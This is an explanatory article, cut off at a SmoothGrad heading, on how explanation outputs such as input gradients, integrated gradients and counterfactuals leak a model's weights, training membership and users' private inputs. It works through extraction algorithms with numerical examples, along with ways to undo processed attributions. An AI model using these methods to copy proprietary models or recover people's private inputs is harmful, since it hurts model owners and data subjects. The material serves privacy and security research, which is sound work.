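# How model explanations such as Grad-CAM and integrated gradients reveal a model's internals to outsiders

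## What an explanation service returns, and what an outsider can want from it

A model explanation is information about why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A lender's model may return "refuse" with a score for each field on the application form. An image classifier may return "cat" with a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the result. An *explanation service* is any interface that takes a caller's input and returns such an explanation, with or without the prediction. Demand is strongest where models affect people's lives, as in medicine, hiring and criminal justice.

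The service computes the explanation from the model, so the explanation reveals some information about the model's internals. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that a company may have good reasons to keep its model secret, but a popular class of explanations quickly reveals it.

### A classifier and its input gradient

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers as input and produces a raw score, called a *logit*, for each class. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Training sets the function's internal numbers, called weights. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the highest-scoring class changes.

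Take a toy lender whose model looks at two features, income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, both in units of 10,000 dollars. The logit for approval is

$$f(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 - 1,$$

and the lender approves when it is positive. An applicant with income 3 and debt 1 gets a logit of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The decision boundary is the straight line $2x_1 = 3x_2 + 1$.

The *input gradient* is the vector of derivatives of the model's output with respect to each input feature. (Training uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the weights.) For the toy lender's logit, it is $(2, -3)$ for every applicant, which are the model's weights. An outsider who has them needs only one applicant's logit to find the remaining constant, $-1$. One gradient query is enough to learn the weight vector of a linear model, as Milli and colleagues note, so the same holds with a thousand features.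 Returning the gradient of the probability instead of the logit gives little extra protection. The vector shrinks to about $(0.21, -0.31)$ for the applicant with probability 0.88, but anyone who also sees that probability can calculate the scaling factor and undo it.

Neural networks are harder to read off, though less so than one might expect. Many of them use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose the lender switches to a small network with two such units:

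$$f(x) = 2\max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0) - 3\max(x_2 - 1,\, 0) - 1.$$

The first unit is active when income exceeds debt, and the second when debt exceeds 1. Their on-off states divide the plane into four regions, and the network is a linear function within each region.

| Income above debt? | Debt above 1? | Logit in this region | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | $2x_1 - 2x_2 - 1$ | $(2, -2)$ |
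| yes | yes | $2x_1 - 5x_2 + 2$ | $(2, -5)$ |
| no | yes | $-3x_2 + 2$ | $(0, -3)$ |
| no | no | $-1$ | $(0, 0)$ |

All applicants in one region share the same gradient. When debt rises past 1, the gradient changes by $(0, -3)$, regardless of which side of the other line the applicant is on. This change equals the second unit's weights, $(0, 1)$, times its output weight, $-3$. The decision boundary also bends where debt equals 1, following $x_1 = x_2 + 0.5$ below that value and $x_1 = 2.5x_2 - 1$ above it.

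Deep ReLU networks behave the same way. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to one region (*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, 2026). Within a region, the network is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Other piecewise-linear units, such as LeakyReLU and Maxout, also have this property (*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, 2024). Each region has its own matrix, whose rows are the gradients of the network's outputs (*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, 2020). The example in the 2020 paper, a two-input network for the exclusive-or problem, has three regions.

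Trained networks have far more cells. According to the same paper, the number of cells typically grows as a power of the number of ReLU units, with the input dimension as the exponent. Image inputs often have a thousand dimensions or more. So a gradient describes the network exactly, but only within one small cell. How much an outsider can learn from many cells depends on neighbouring cells sharing nearly all their weights.

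### The kinds of explanation on offer

An *attribution* is an explanation that gives each input feature or image region a number for its influence on the output. A raw-gradient explanation is the input gradient, which is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and is often drawn as a saliency map over an image. Processed gradients, such as integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, average, multiply or otherwise alter input gradients. Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, combines the feature maps of a late layer into a coarse heatmap of the regions that favoured a class. LIME fits a simple linear model to the target model's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP divides the output among the features using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among players.

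A *counterfactual explanation* is an input close to the submitted one that the model classifies differently. The toy network refuses an applicant with income 2 and debt 1.3, and a counterfactual would show that the applicant would have been approved with a debt just under 1.2. This is useful to the applicant, but it also reveals a point almost on the decision boundary.

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, separates attributions computed by passes through the network (gradients and related methods) from those computed by altering the input and observing the output (LIME, SHAP). Computing an exact gradient requires access to the model's internals, so a service that returns one releases something the caller could otherwise only estimate. LIME requires only answers to queries, so an outsider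 with enough queries can run it without the explanation service.

Commercial platforms mostly offer the processed kinds. On Google's Vertex AI, a request for an explanation returns the prediction plus a score for each feature or an overlay on the image, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*. The methods are sampled Shapley values, integrated gradients and XRAI, which pools integrated gradients over image regions. The service can also return the stored examples most similar to the input. When these come from the training set, as they typically do, users can see training records without an attack. Google Cloud deprecated this product in March 2026 and will shut down its interfaces on March 16, 2027, pointing users to the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries. BigQuery ML, the company's machine-learning tool for databases, explains linear models by multiplying the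 model weight by the standardized feature value, according to Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview*.

Amazon's equivalent is SageMaker Clarify. AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify* describes how a live endpoint can return feature attributions, which come from the SHAP library, along with predictions. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing customers can still use it. AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends using SHAP directly.

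Microsoft's Azure offers the most detailed output of the group. In a preview feature for image classifiers, the endpoint can return both a heatmap and the full array of attribution numbers, computed with the customer's choice of XRAI, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or guided Grad-CAM. At the default crop size in Microsoft's *Set up AutoML to train computer vision models*, that array has 3 × 224 × 224 entries, or 150,528 numbers for one image and one class. For tabular data, Microsoft trains a simpler tree-based model to mimic the original and applies SHAP to the simpler model. Its Responsible AI dashboard also includes counterfactual analysis. IBM's customers choose between SHAP and LIME, according to IBM's *Configuring explainability*. For two-class models, IBM also offers contrastive explanations, which are closely related to counterfactuals.

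None of these methods is the plain input gradient, so the cleanest mathematical results about leakage do not apply directly to the platforms. The endpoints return explanations to the customer who deployed the model, and a member of the public sees them only if that customer's application passes them on.

### Three things an outsider may be after

An outsider may want the model itself. *Model extraction* means building a copy of the *target model*, the one behind the service, using the service's answers to queries. The copy is called a *surrogate*. According to Milli and colleagues, an owner would mind because the model has competitive value, people who know it can game it, and it may leak sensitive information about its training data. A surrogate also makes it easier to practice other attacks, since its owner can query it without limit.

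Another aim is to learn facts about the training data. *Membership inference* means deciding whether a given record was in it. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals that the person had the disease. Attackers often prepare by training their own *shadow models* on similar data. Because they know which records went into a shadow model, they can study how members and non-members differ.

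An outsider may also want *input reconstruction*, which means recovering all or part of a private input from the explanation a service returned for it. The victim is someone who used the service and may not appear in the training data, so methods that stop a model from memorizing its training records do not address the problem. Even partial recovery can be harmful, for instance when it reveals the person's race or sex.

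Researchers have studied some of these goals more than others. In their survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) found 25 studies that use explanations in an attack. Thirteen concern extraction, nine concern membership inference, and four concern the reconstruction of records or hidden attributes. One study is counted under both extraction and membership inference.

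### Why "black-box" is too coarse, and how explanations get out

Security papers usually divide attackers into white-box, who can see the weights, and black-box, who can only send queries. This division is too coarse for services that return explanations, because black-box services can reveal very different amounts per query. In the setting that Milli and colleagues analyse, the weights are hidden, but every query returns the function's exact value and exact input gradient. For the toy linear lender, one such query reveals the entire model. A service that returns only "approve" or "refuse" is also a black box, but it reveals at most one bit per query.

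Oksuz and colleagues therefore keep apart what the attacker knows about the model and what the interface discloses. A full description of an attack, in their scheme, also states its goal, its auxiliary data, its query budget and how the explanation reached the attacker. They identify five routes:

1. The service returns the explanation in reply to the outsider's own query.
2. The outsider derives an explanation from predictions alone, for example by training a surrogate and explaining that. Switching off the explanation feature does not close this route.
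3. A report made for somebody else gets out, because its owner shares it or a thief intercepts it. The attacker may first practise on explanations of their own inputs, then apply what they have learned to the stranger's report.
4. Someone with privileged access uses quantities that exist only during training or debugging, such as a self-influence score, which measures how far a training record affects the model's loss on that same record.
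5. The owner publishes a global explainer, a simple model that approximates the whole target. After release, no limit on queries applies to it.

The routes also differ in whose data is at stake. A person who asks why the lender refused them already knows their own income and has no reason to reconstruct it from the reply, but someone who steals a file containing the same explanation might. According to the survey, researchers should therefore specify the caller, the person whose record the service explained, and the adversary separately, since they may or may not be the same person.

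### Measuring what the explanation adds

An attack that succeeds with explanations might have succeeded without them. *Marginal leakage* is how much better an attack does with the explanation than the same attack does without it. In the notation of Oksuz and colleagues,

$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q),$$

where $M$ is the attack's score, $A$ the attack, $o$ the model's prediction, $e$ the explanation, $K$ the attacker's background knowledge and $Q$ the query budget. (When the score is an error, so that lower is better, the sign flips.) If an attack scores 93% with explanations and 90% without, on the same thousand queries, the explanations are responsible for three points.

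Many published comparisons do not meet this standard. They change the optimizer, the query strategy or the surrogate's architecture when they add the explanation, so the improvement could have several causes. Query budgets are also hard to compare. One request for a LIME explanation may trigger many evaluations of the model inside the service, and one gradient reply may contain thousands of numbers, but each counts as a single query.

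Extraction is usually scored by *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target model give the same label. Fidelity differs from accuracy, because two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs if they never err on the same ones. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested. A surrogate can match a decision tree on ordinary test data and still miss whole branches that such data rarely reaches.

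Membership inference needs more care, because averages hide the worst cases. Consider an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members that identifies ten members with certainty and flips a coin for everyone else. Its expected accuracy is 50.25%, which looks like no leak even though ten members are exposed. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common summary equal to the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, would also stay close to chance. *TPR at low FPR* does reveal the leak. It is the share of members the attack identifies (the true-positive rate) when the share of non-members it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate) is held very low, for example at 0.1%. Guessing would find 0.1% of members at that setting, and this attack finds at least 1%. The measure needs a large test set, because with 1,000 non-members a rate of 0.1% allows exactly one false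 alarm.

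## How raw gradients give away a network's weights

For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, one gradient query returns $w$, as with the toy lender. An outsider who sees only the model's outputs needs one query per feature, or 784 queries for a model that reads 28-by-28-pixel images. Milli and colleagues proved that gradients give a similar advantage against a neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their proof is an algorithm that recovers the network exactly.

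The network has $d$ input features and $h$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0).$$

The *hidden vector* $A_i$ holds unit $i$'s weights on the input features, and the output weight $w_i$ sets how much the unit adds to the output or subtracts from it. Only the active units, those with a positive $A_i \cdot x$, contribute to the gradient:

$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_{i\,:\,A_i \cdot x > 0} w_i A_i.$$

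The product $w_i A_i$ is the unit's *weighted vector*. An outsider who has all $h$ weighted vectors, and knows on which side of its boundary each unit is active, can compute $f$ at any input. The outsider doesn't need to know $w_i$ and $A_i$ separately, because doubling $A_i$ and halving $w_i$ leaves $f$ unchanged. Milli and colleagues therefore give every $A_i$ length 1.

### Recovering one unit at a time

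A single gradient combines the weighted vectors of all the active units. The algorithm separates them by comparing gradients at two points where only one unit's state differs.

1. Draw two random vectors $u$ and $v$, and send queries only from the line $u + tv$. Each unit's input changes steadily along this line, so each unit switches on or off exactly once.
2. Compare the gradients at the two ends and the midpoint of a long segment. If the left end and the midpoint differ, some unit switches in the left half, so keep that half. Otherwise keep the right half. Repeat until the remaining piece is so short that it almost certainly contains only one switch.
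3. Subtract the gradient at the left end of this piece from the gradient at its right end. Every unit that kept its state cancels out. What remains is $w_i A_i$ if unit $i$ switched on, or $-w_i A_i$ if it switched off.
4. Start a new search from the right end of the piece, and continue until all $h$ units have turned up.
5. Use function values to settle each unit's orientation, meaning the side of its boundary on which it is active.

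Take a network with two features and two hidden units. The output weights are 3 and −5, and the hidden vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$:

$$f(x) = 3\max(x_1,\, 0) - 5\max(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2,\, 0).$$

The outsider knows only that there are two hidden units. Suppose the random draw gives the line $(0.5, -1) + t(1, 1)$. Along it, unit 1 receives the input $0.5 + t$ and unit 2 receives $1.4t - 0.5$, so unit 1 switches at $t = -0.5$ and unit 2 at $t \approx 0.357$.

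| Part of the line | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t < -0.5$ | off | off | $(0, 0)$ |
| $-0.5 < t < 0.357$ | on | off | $(3, 0)$ |
| $t > 0.357$ | on | on | $(0, -4)$ |

The outsider sees only the last column, one query at a time. Queries at $t = -3$, $0$ and $3$ return $(0, 0)$, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, -4)$. The gradients at the left end and the midpoint differ, so the outsider searches the left half next. There, $t = -1.5$ and $t = -0.75$ still give $(0, 0)$, while $t = -0.375$ gives $(3, 0)$. The gradient therefore changes by $(3, 0)$ somewhere between −0.75 and −0.375. A careful outsider would keep halving this gap to make it unlikely that it contains two switches. The outsider then searches to the right of the gap and finds the other change, $(0, -4) - (3, 0) = (-3, -4)$.

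The jump of $(3, 0)$ means that either a unit with weighted vector $(3, 0)$ switched on or a unit with weighted vector $(-3, 0)$ switched off. The jump of $(-3, -4)$ is ambiguous in the same way. To decide, the outsider asks for the function's value at $(1, 1)$, which lies in the same cell as the right end of the line. Only units that switched on are active there, so unit 1 must contribute either 3 or 0, and unit 2 either −7 or 0. The four combinations give −4, 3, −7 and 0. The service returns $f(1, 1) = -4$, so both units switched on. Scaling the hidden vectors to length 1 gives $3 \times (1, 0)$ and $-5 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, which is the original network.

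With many units, the algorithm finds all the orientations together by solving $2h$ linear equations. The equations use the function's values at $h$ points in one cell and at their mirror images through the origin, where every unit is in the opposite state.

### How many queries it takes

Milli and colleagues proved that, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, the algorithm finds a function identical to $f$ after on the order of $h \log(h/\delta)$ queries, each of which returns both a value and a gradient. When the algorithm fails, it reports the failure. The number of queries does not depend on the number of input features $d$, so copying a model that takes million-pixel images requires no more queries than copying one that takes thousand-pixel images if their hidden layers have the same width.

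The factor $h$ arises because each unit needs its own search, and the logarithm comes from the halving. In the proof, the segment's length grows as $h^2$ and the gap between switches that the search must resolve shrinks roughly as $1/h^3$, so the number of halvings per unit grows only with $\log h$. Nearly parallel hidden vectors tend to switch close together, which adds only a few halvings but requires the service to answer accurately at points very close to each other.

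The theorem's query count is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum any algorithm would need. The network has $dh + h$ parameters, and each reply contains $d + 1$ numbers, so an outsider needs about $h$ replies just to receive enough numbers. A query that returns only a value supplies one number, so an outsider would need at least on the order of $dh$ value queries. For 784 pixels and 100 hidden units, the minimum is 100 gradient replies, compared with 78,500 values.

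Values alone are enough, though. An outsider can estimate each entry of the gradient by changing one feature by a small step $s$ and watching the output:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{f(x + s e_j) - f(x)}{s},$$

where $e_j$ is a vector with 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. For most functions this *finite difference* is an approximation. For a ReLU network it is exact as long as both points lie in the same cell. In the example, the value at $(0.5, -1)$ is 1.5. Raising the first feature to 0.51 gives 1.53, and raising the second to −0.99 leaves 1.5 unchanged, so three values reveal the gradient $(3, 0)$. Milli and colleagues proved that their algorithm still works with gradients estimated in this way, using on the order of $dh \log(h/\delta)$ value queries.

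Returned gradients therefore reduce the number of queries needed for exact recovery by a factor of about $d$, though exact recovery is possible without them. The reduction hardly matters in the two-feature example, but for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528, and the reduction could determine whether the attack fits within a query limit.

Gradients also help when the service rounds its replies. A finite difference divides by the step $s$, so a small step magnifies any error in the values. If the service in the example rounds to two decimals and the outsider uses a step of 0.001, both values are returned as 1.50 and the estimated slope is 0 instead of 3. A gradient rounded to two decimals would still be $(3.00, 0.00)$. Larger steps can make the value-based attack work again, at least partly. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) attacks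 a network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, after rounding the outputs to four decimals. Increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.30 raised the score for recovering the units' directions from 0.33 to 0.92. In a ReLU network, the size of the cells limits how large a step an outsider can use.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The theorem requires the hidden vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that no hidden vector is a weighted sum of the others. This rules out any network with more hidden units than input features. The binary search depends on independence because it ensures that different sets of active units produce different gradients, so if the gradients at both ends of a segment match, no unit switched in between.

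Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give an example that defeats the search. With particular numbers filled in, it is

$$F(x) = \max(x - 0.3,\, 0) + \max(x - 0.31,\, 0) - \max(2x - 0.61,\, 0).$$

This function is zero everywhere except for a small bump between 0.3 and 0.31. Its slope is 0 before the bump, then 1, then −1, then 0 again. Starting a binary search from −1 and 1, the outsider gets a slope of 0 at both ends and at the midpoint, so they can't tell which half contains the bump and have to step along the line until a query lands on it. If the bump were a thousand times narrower, stepping would take a thousand times longer, whereas a working binary search would need only about ten more halvings.

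Chen and colleagues nonetheless found an algorithm that uses only output values and handles every network with one hidden layer, including those with biases and those with more units than features. They proved that switches can crowd together and cancel like this only when the network contains clusters of nearly identical units, and that a much smaller network can approximate each cluster. Their algorithm cuts a random line into equal intervals, collects the differences between gradients at the midpoints, and uses linear regression to combine the units it finds. The number of queries is polynomial in the size of the network, the size of its weights and the accuracy required. The copy is close to the target on average over random Gaussian inputs, but it is not exact, because no bounded number of queries can recover every weight of an arbitrary network.

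Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network*, still recover the network exactly but don't assume independence. They assume instead that the weights are in general position, which means, among other things, that no two pieces of the function along a coordinate axis have the same formula. The bump network violates this assumption because it is zero on both sides of the bump, but tiny random changes to a network's weights are enough to satisfy it. Their algorithm also doesn't need to determine each unit's orientation. Since $\max(-z, 0) = \max(z, 0) - z$, a unit with the wrong orientation differs from the right one only by a linear function. The outsider can therefore subtract the recovered units one by one, in either orientation, and read off the linear function that remains.

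Milli and colleagues' network also has no biases, the constants that many networks add to each unit's input. A bias shifts a unit's boundary away from the origin but does not change its weighted vector, so subtracting gradients still works, and the boundary's position reveals the bias. Only the mirror-image trick for orientations fails, and Daniely and Granot's method does not need it.

The algorithm's need for exact gradients is harder to relax. It checks whether two gradients differ at all, so noise would make it detect switches everywhere, and coarse rounding would hide units with small weights. Processed gradients such as integrated gradients and SmoothGrad violate this assumption by design. In their experiments on image classifiers, Milli and colleagues trained a surrogate to match the gradients instead of using the exact algorithm.

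### Deeper networks

With more hidden layers, a change in the gradient still isolates one unit, but the outsider sees that unit through all the layers before it. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, describe the change for a network with several outputs. Stack the gradients of all the outputs as the rows of a matrix $J$. If exactly one unit switches between two neighbouring cells, then

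$$J_1 - J_2 = c\, r^{\top}.$$

The vector $r$ is the unit's weight vector carried back to the input through the earlier layers, and $c$ measures how strongly the unit affects each output. Every row of the difference is a multiple of $r$, so $r$ can be recovered up to scale from the gradient of a single class. Gradients for several classes repeatedly measure the same direction, and Abad and colleagues show that combining them improves the estimate when the network computes with limited precision.

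For a unit in the first layer, $r$ is the unit's own weight vector up to scale. For a later unit, the outsider must already know the earlier layers to undo their effect. Attacks on deep networks therefore recover the first layer, remove its effect, and treat the next layer as the new first one, with errors accumulating from layer to layer. Some earlier units are also inactive at any given input, and the gradient there doesn't reveal the weights attached to them, so the attack has to combine information from many cells to recover each weight vector.

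Most of this work uses output values rather than gradients. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov started the current line of research in 2020, when they recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters from about 3 million queries. In practice, their method stalled after the third hidden layer. Liu and colleagues fixed it and extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. For one trained on handwritten digits, the attack took under two hours on a desktop processor and about 300 million queries. That network has fewer than 7,000 parameters, so the attack used over 40,000 queries per parameter, compared with about 30 for the shallower network of 2020.

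The attack recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output, but the copy had all the weights it needed for only 75% of inputs drawn at random from a large box. Most of the weights are in the first layer, which the attack recovered completely. The few missing weights were in later layers, where a single weight can affect the output for a large share of inputs. On a network with sixteen units per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer.

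Labels alone can also reveal the weights. As in the toy lender's network, the decision boundary bends where it crosses a unit's switching boundary. The gradient of the difference between the two class scores is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so an outsider who traces the boundary on both sides of a bend learns the directions of two gradients, but not their lengths. One bend narrows a first-layer unit's weight vector to a plane, and a second bend caused by the same unit usually determines the vector's direction. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in an attack whose running time was meant to grow only polynomially with the size of the network.

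Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute that claim. In trained networks they found units that are active on almost every input. Such a unit causes almost no bends, and the number of queries needed to observe it switching can grow exponentially with depth. Liu and colleagues had argued that an always-active unit does no harm, because it acts as a fixed linear function that the last layer can absorb. Ito and colleagues reply that leaving out its weights corrupts the recovery of later layers. One of Liu and colleagues' own results supports them for units that are almost always active. In a network trained on photographs, a single missing weight of a unit that was active 98% of the time sharply reduced the share of inputs the copy could handle. Returned gradients would not remove the difficulty, since a unit that never switches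 never changes the gradient. Ito and colleagues' remedy is to infer the missing weights from the behaviour of the next layer.

The same three researchers then completed the attack on trained networks using labels alone. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, extracted image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of sixteen units each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of random-noise inputs, which does not directly measure how closely they match on pictures.

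Until recently, nearly all of these attacks assumed that the outsider knew the number of layers and their widths. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement for fully connected networks. Its attack guesses a layer's width, then uses the weight vectors it recovers in the next layer to correct the guess. If the guess is three units too large, those vectors end in exactly three zeros. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did the same for convolutional networks, the standard design for images. A convolutional unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, so the pattern of zeros in its recovered weight vector reveals the size of the patch. The attack recovered the architecture of every network tested, from raw outputs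 and from labels.

These attacks are still far from working on the models that companies typically deploy. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that they mostly need 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple ReLU networks, and rules them out for larger convolutional networks that compute with 16-bit numbers. Less precise outputs are a weaker obstacle. Rounding disrupts the search for switches, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites the label-only attacks as evidence that lower output precision does not generally prevent extraction.

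It is less clear for deep networks than for shallow ones how many measurements a returned gradient would replace. To recover a first-layer unit from output values, an outsider must measure slopes in about $d$ directions, and one gradient replaces them all. A later unit has only one unknown weight per unit in the previous layer, so in a narrow network the outsider needs far fewer slopes and a gradient replaces fewer measurements. Milli and colleagues left open whether $kh$ gradient queries, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to recover a network with $k$ layers of $h$ units.

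## What integrated gradients and other processed gradients still reveal

The recovery algorithm in the previous section needs raw input gradients, but the commercial platforms that use gradients return processed ones. An outsider can undo some of the processing with simple arithmetic. Other kinds of processing remove information about the weights but can reveal more about the input.

### Input times gradient

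The simplest processed gradient multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

$$x_i \times \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the product estimates how much the feature contributed to this particular score. In a linear model the estimate is exact. For the toy lender's applicant with income 3 and debt 1, the products are $(6, -3)$, which add up to the logit of 2 when the constant $-1$ is included. Google's BigQuery ML explains linear models in much the same way.

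The applicant knows their own income and debt, so they can divide by them to get the weights, $(2, -3)$. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) therefore treats releasing the product as equivalent to releasing the gradient. The division fails only for features with a value of zero. An applicant without debt gets a zero for debt whatever its weight. In an example from *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background if black is encoded as 0. An outsider who chooses their own queries can avoid zeros.

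Someone who steals another applicant's explanation doesn't know the input, but they can recover it if they already know the lender's weights. Dividing the explanation $(6, -3)$ by the weights $(2, -3)$ gives $(3, 1)$, the applicant's income and debt.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with functions that level off. Its example is $f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so it attributes none of the output of 1 to $x$.

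Integrated gradients compare the input $x$ with a *baseline* $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by how far each feature moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

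In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution to $x$ is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Variants replace the straight line with another path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the original as still the most widely used of these methods.

Integrated gradients have a property called *completeness*:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

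The sum of the attributions therefore reveals the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, even if the service hides its scores and returns only a label. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline with a score near zero, and the attributions then sum to roughly the input's score. Given enough queries, an attacker can extract a ReLU network from its output values alone, and each explanation supplies one.

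The individual attributions reveal more, because dividing each one by $x_i - x'_i$ gives the average derivative along the path, which for a linear model is the weight. If the baseline is secret, an outsider needs two queries instead of one to find a linear model's weights. Suppose the toy lender's baseline is an applicant with income 2 and debt 1. An applicant at $(3, 1)$ gets attributions of $(2, 0)$, and one at $(4, 2)$ gets $(4, -3)$. Both features are 1 higher for the second applicant, so the differences in the attributions, 2 and $-3$, are the weights. The outsider can then work out the baseline too.

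The network that Milli and colleagues analysed has no biases, so multiplying an input by a positive number never changes which units are active. The whole path from a zero baseline to the input therefore lies in one cell. The average gradient along the path equals the gradient at the input, so the exact recovery algorithm works without extra queries.

### Recovering the gradient from two queries on one ray

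In a network with biases, the path usually crosses several cells and a single reply mixes their gradients. Two replies can still isolate the gradient at the end of the path. This is a calculation from the definition, not an experimental result. Take a zero baseline and submit $tx$, the input $x$ scaled by a number $t$. Substituting $s = \alpha t$ gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(tx) = t x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha t x)\, d\alpha = x_i\int_0^t \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(s x)\, ds,$$

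and differentiating with respect to $t$ leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{IG}_i(tx) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx).$$

Lengthening the path adds only the gradient along the new segment to the integral. An outsider can therefore estimate the gradient by querying two nearby points on the same ray, subtracting one attribution from the other, and dividing by the change in $t$ and by $x_i$. For a ReLU network, this estimate is exact if both points lie in the same cell.

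For $f(x) = \max(2x_1 + x_2 - 1,\, 0)$, the gradient is zero along the first third of the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$ along the rest. The integrated gradients attributions at $(1, 1)$ are therefore $(4/3, 2/3)$. At $(1.1, 1.1)$ they are about $(1.533, 0.767)$. Dividing the difference, $(0.2, 0.1)$, by 0.1 gives the raw gradient, $(2, 1)$.

The outsider needs two queries to recover each gradient, so about twice as many in total as with raw gradients. The outsider can then use the recovered gradients in attacks designed for raw ones, such as MEGEX, a method that Oksuz and colleagues describe for training a copy of the model without the original data.

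The calculation needs exact, signed, unscaled attributions and a known baseline. The table shows the results of the same two queries when the service doesn't meet these conditions.

| What the service does | Reply at (1, 1) | Reply at (1.1, 1.1) | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns exact attributions | (1.333, 0.667) | (1.533, 0.767) | (2, 1) |
| Uses a secret baseline of (0, −1) | (1, 1) | (1.177, 1.123) | (1.77, 1.23) |
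| Integrates in 300 steps | (1.333, 0.667) | (1.54, 0.77) | (2.07, 1.03) |
| Integrates in 20 steps | (1.4, 0.7) | (1.54, 0.77) | (1.4, 0.7) |
| Rounds to whole numbers | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (10, 0) |
| Scales the largest attribution to 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

An outsider can get around several of these obstacles. Submitting the baseline returns zero for every feature, so an outsider can easily test likely baselines, such as an all-black image. If the baseline is known but isn't zero, the ray starts at the baseline.

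Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the true value. The 20-step reply at $(1, 1)$ is exactly 5% too high, which hardly matters to someone reading the explanation but ruins the estimate. Coarse integration is still a poor defence, because with a single step their formula evaluates the gradient only at the input itself, so a zero baseline gives input times gradient.

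As with finite differences, a larger step reduces the effect of rounding as long as both points stay in the same cell. In this example the cell is unbounded. A query at $(11, 11)$ returns $(21, 11)$ after rounding, and subtracting $(1, 1)$ and dividing by 10 gives $(2, 1)$ again.

An outsider can use completeness to undo scaling if the service also returns logits. The scaled attributions at $(1, 1)$ add up to 1.5, but the outputs at the input and the baseline differ by 2, so the outsider multiplies the attributions by 4/3. This no longer works if the service takes absolute values, because the attributions then need not add up to the output difference.

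A curved path is harder to deal with. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a variant whose path need not be straight. Completeness still holds, so the sum of the attributions still reveals the output difference, but two inputs on one ray may no longer share a path. ReLU networks also pose a technical problem. Their gradient jumps at cell borders, so the integral may be undefined, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out. This should matter only when a path runs along a border, which almost never happens with a randomly chosen query.

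### SmoothGrad

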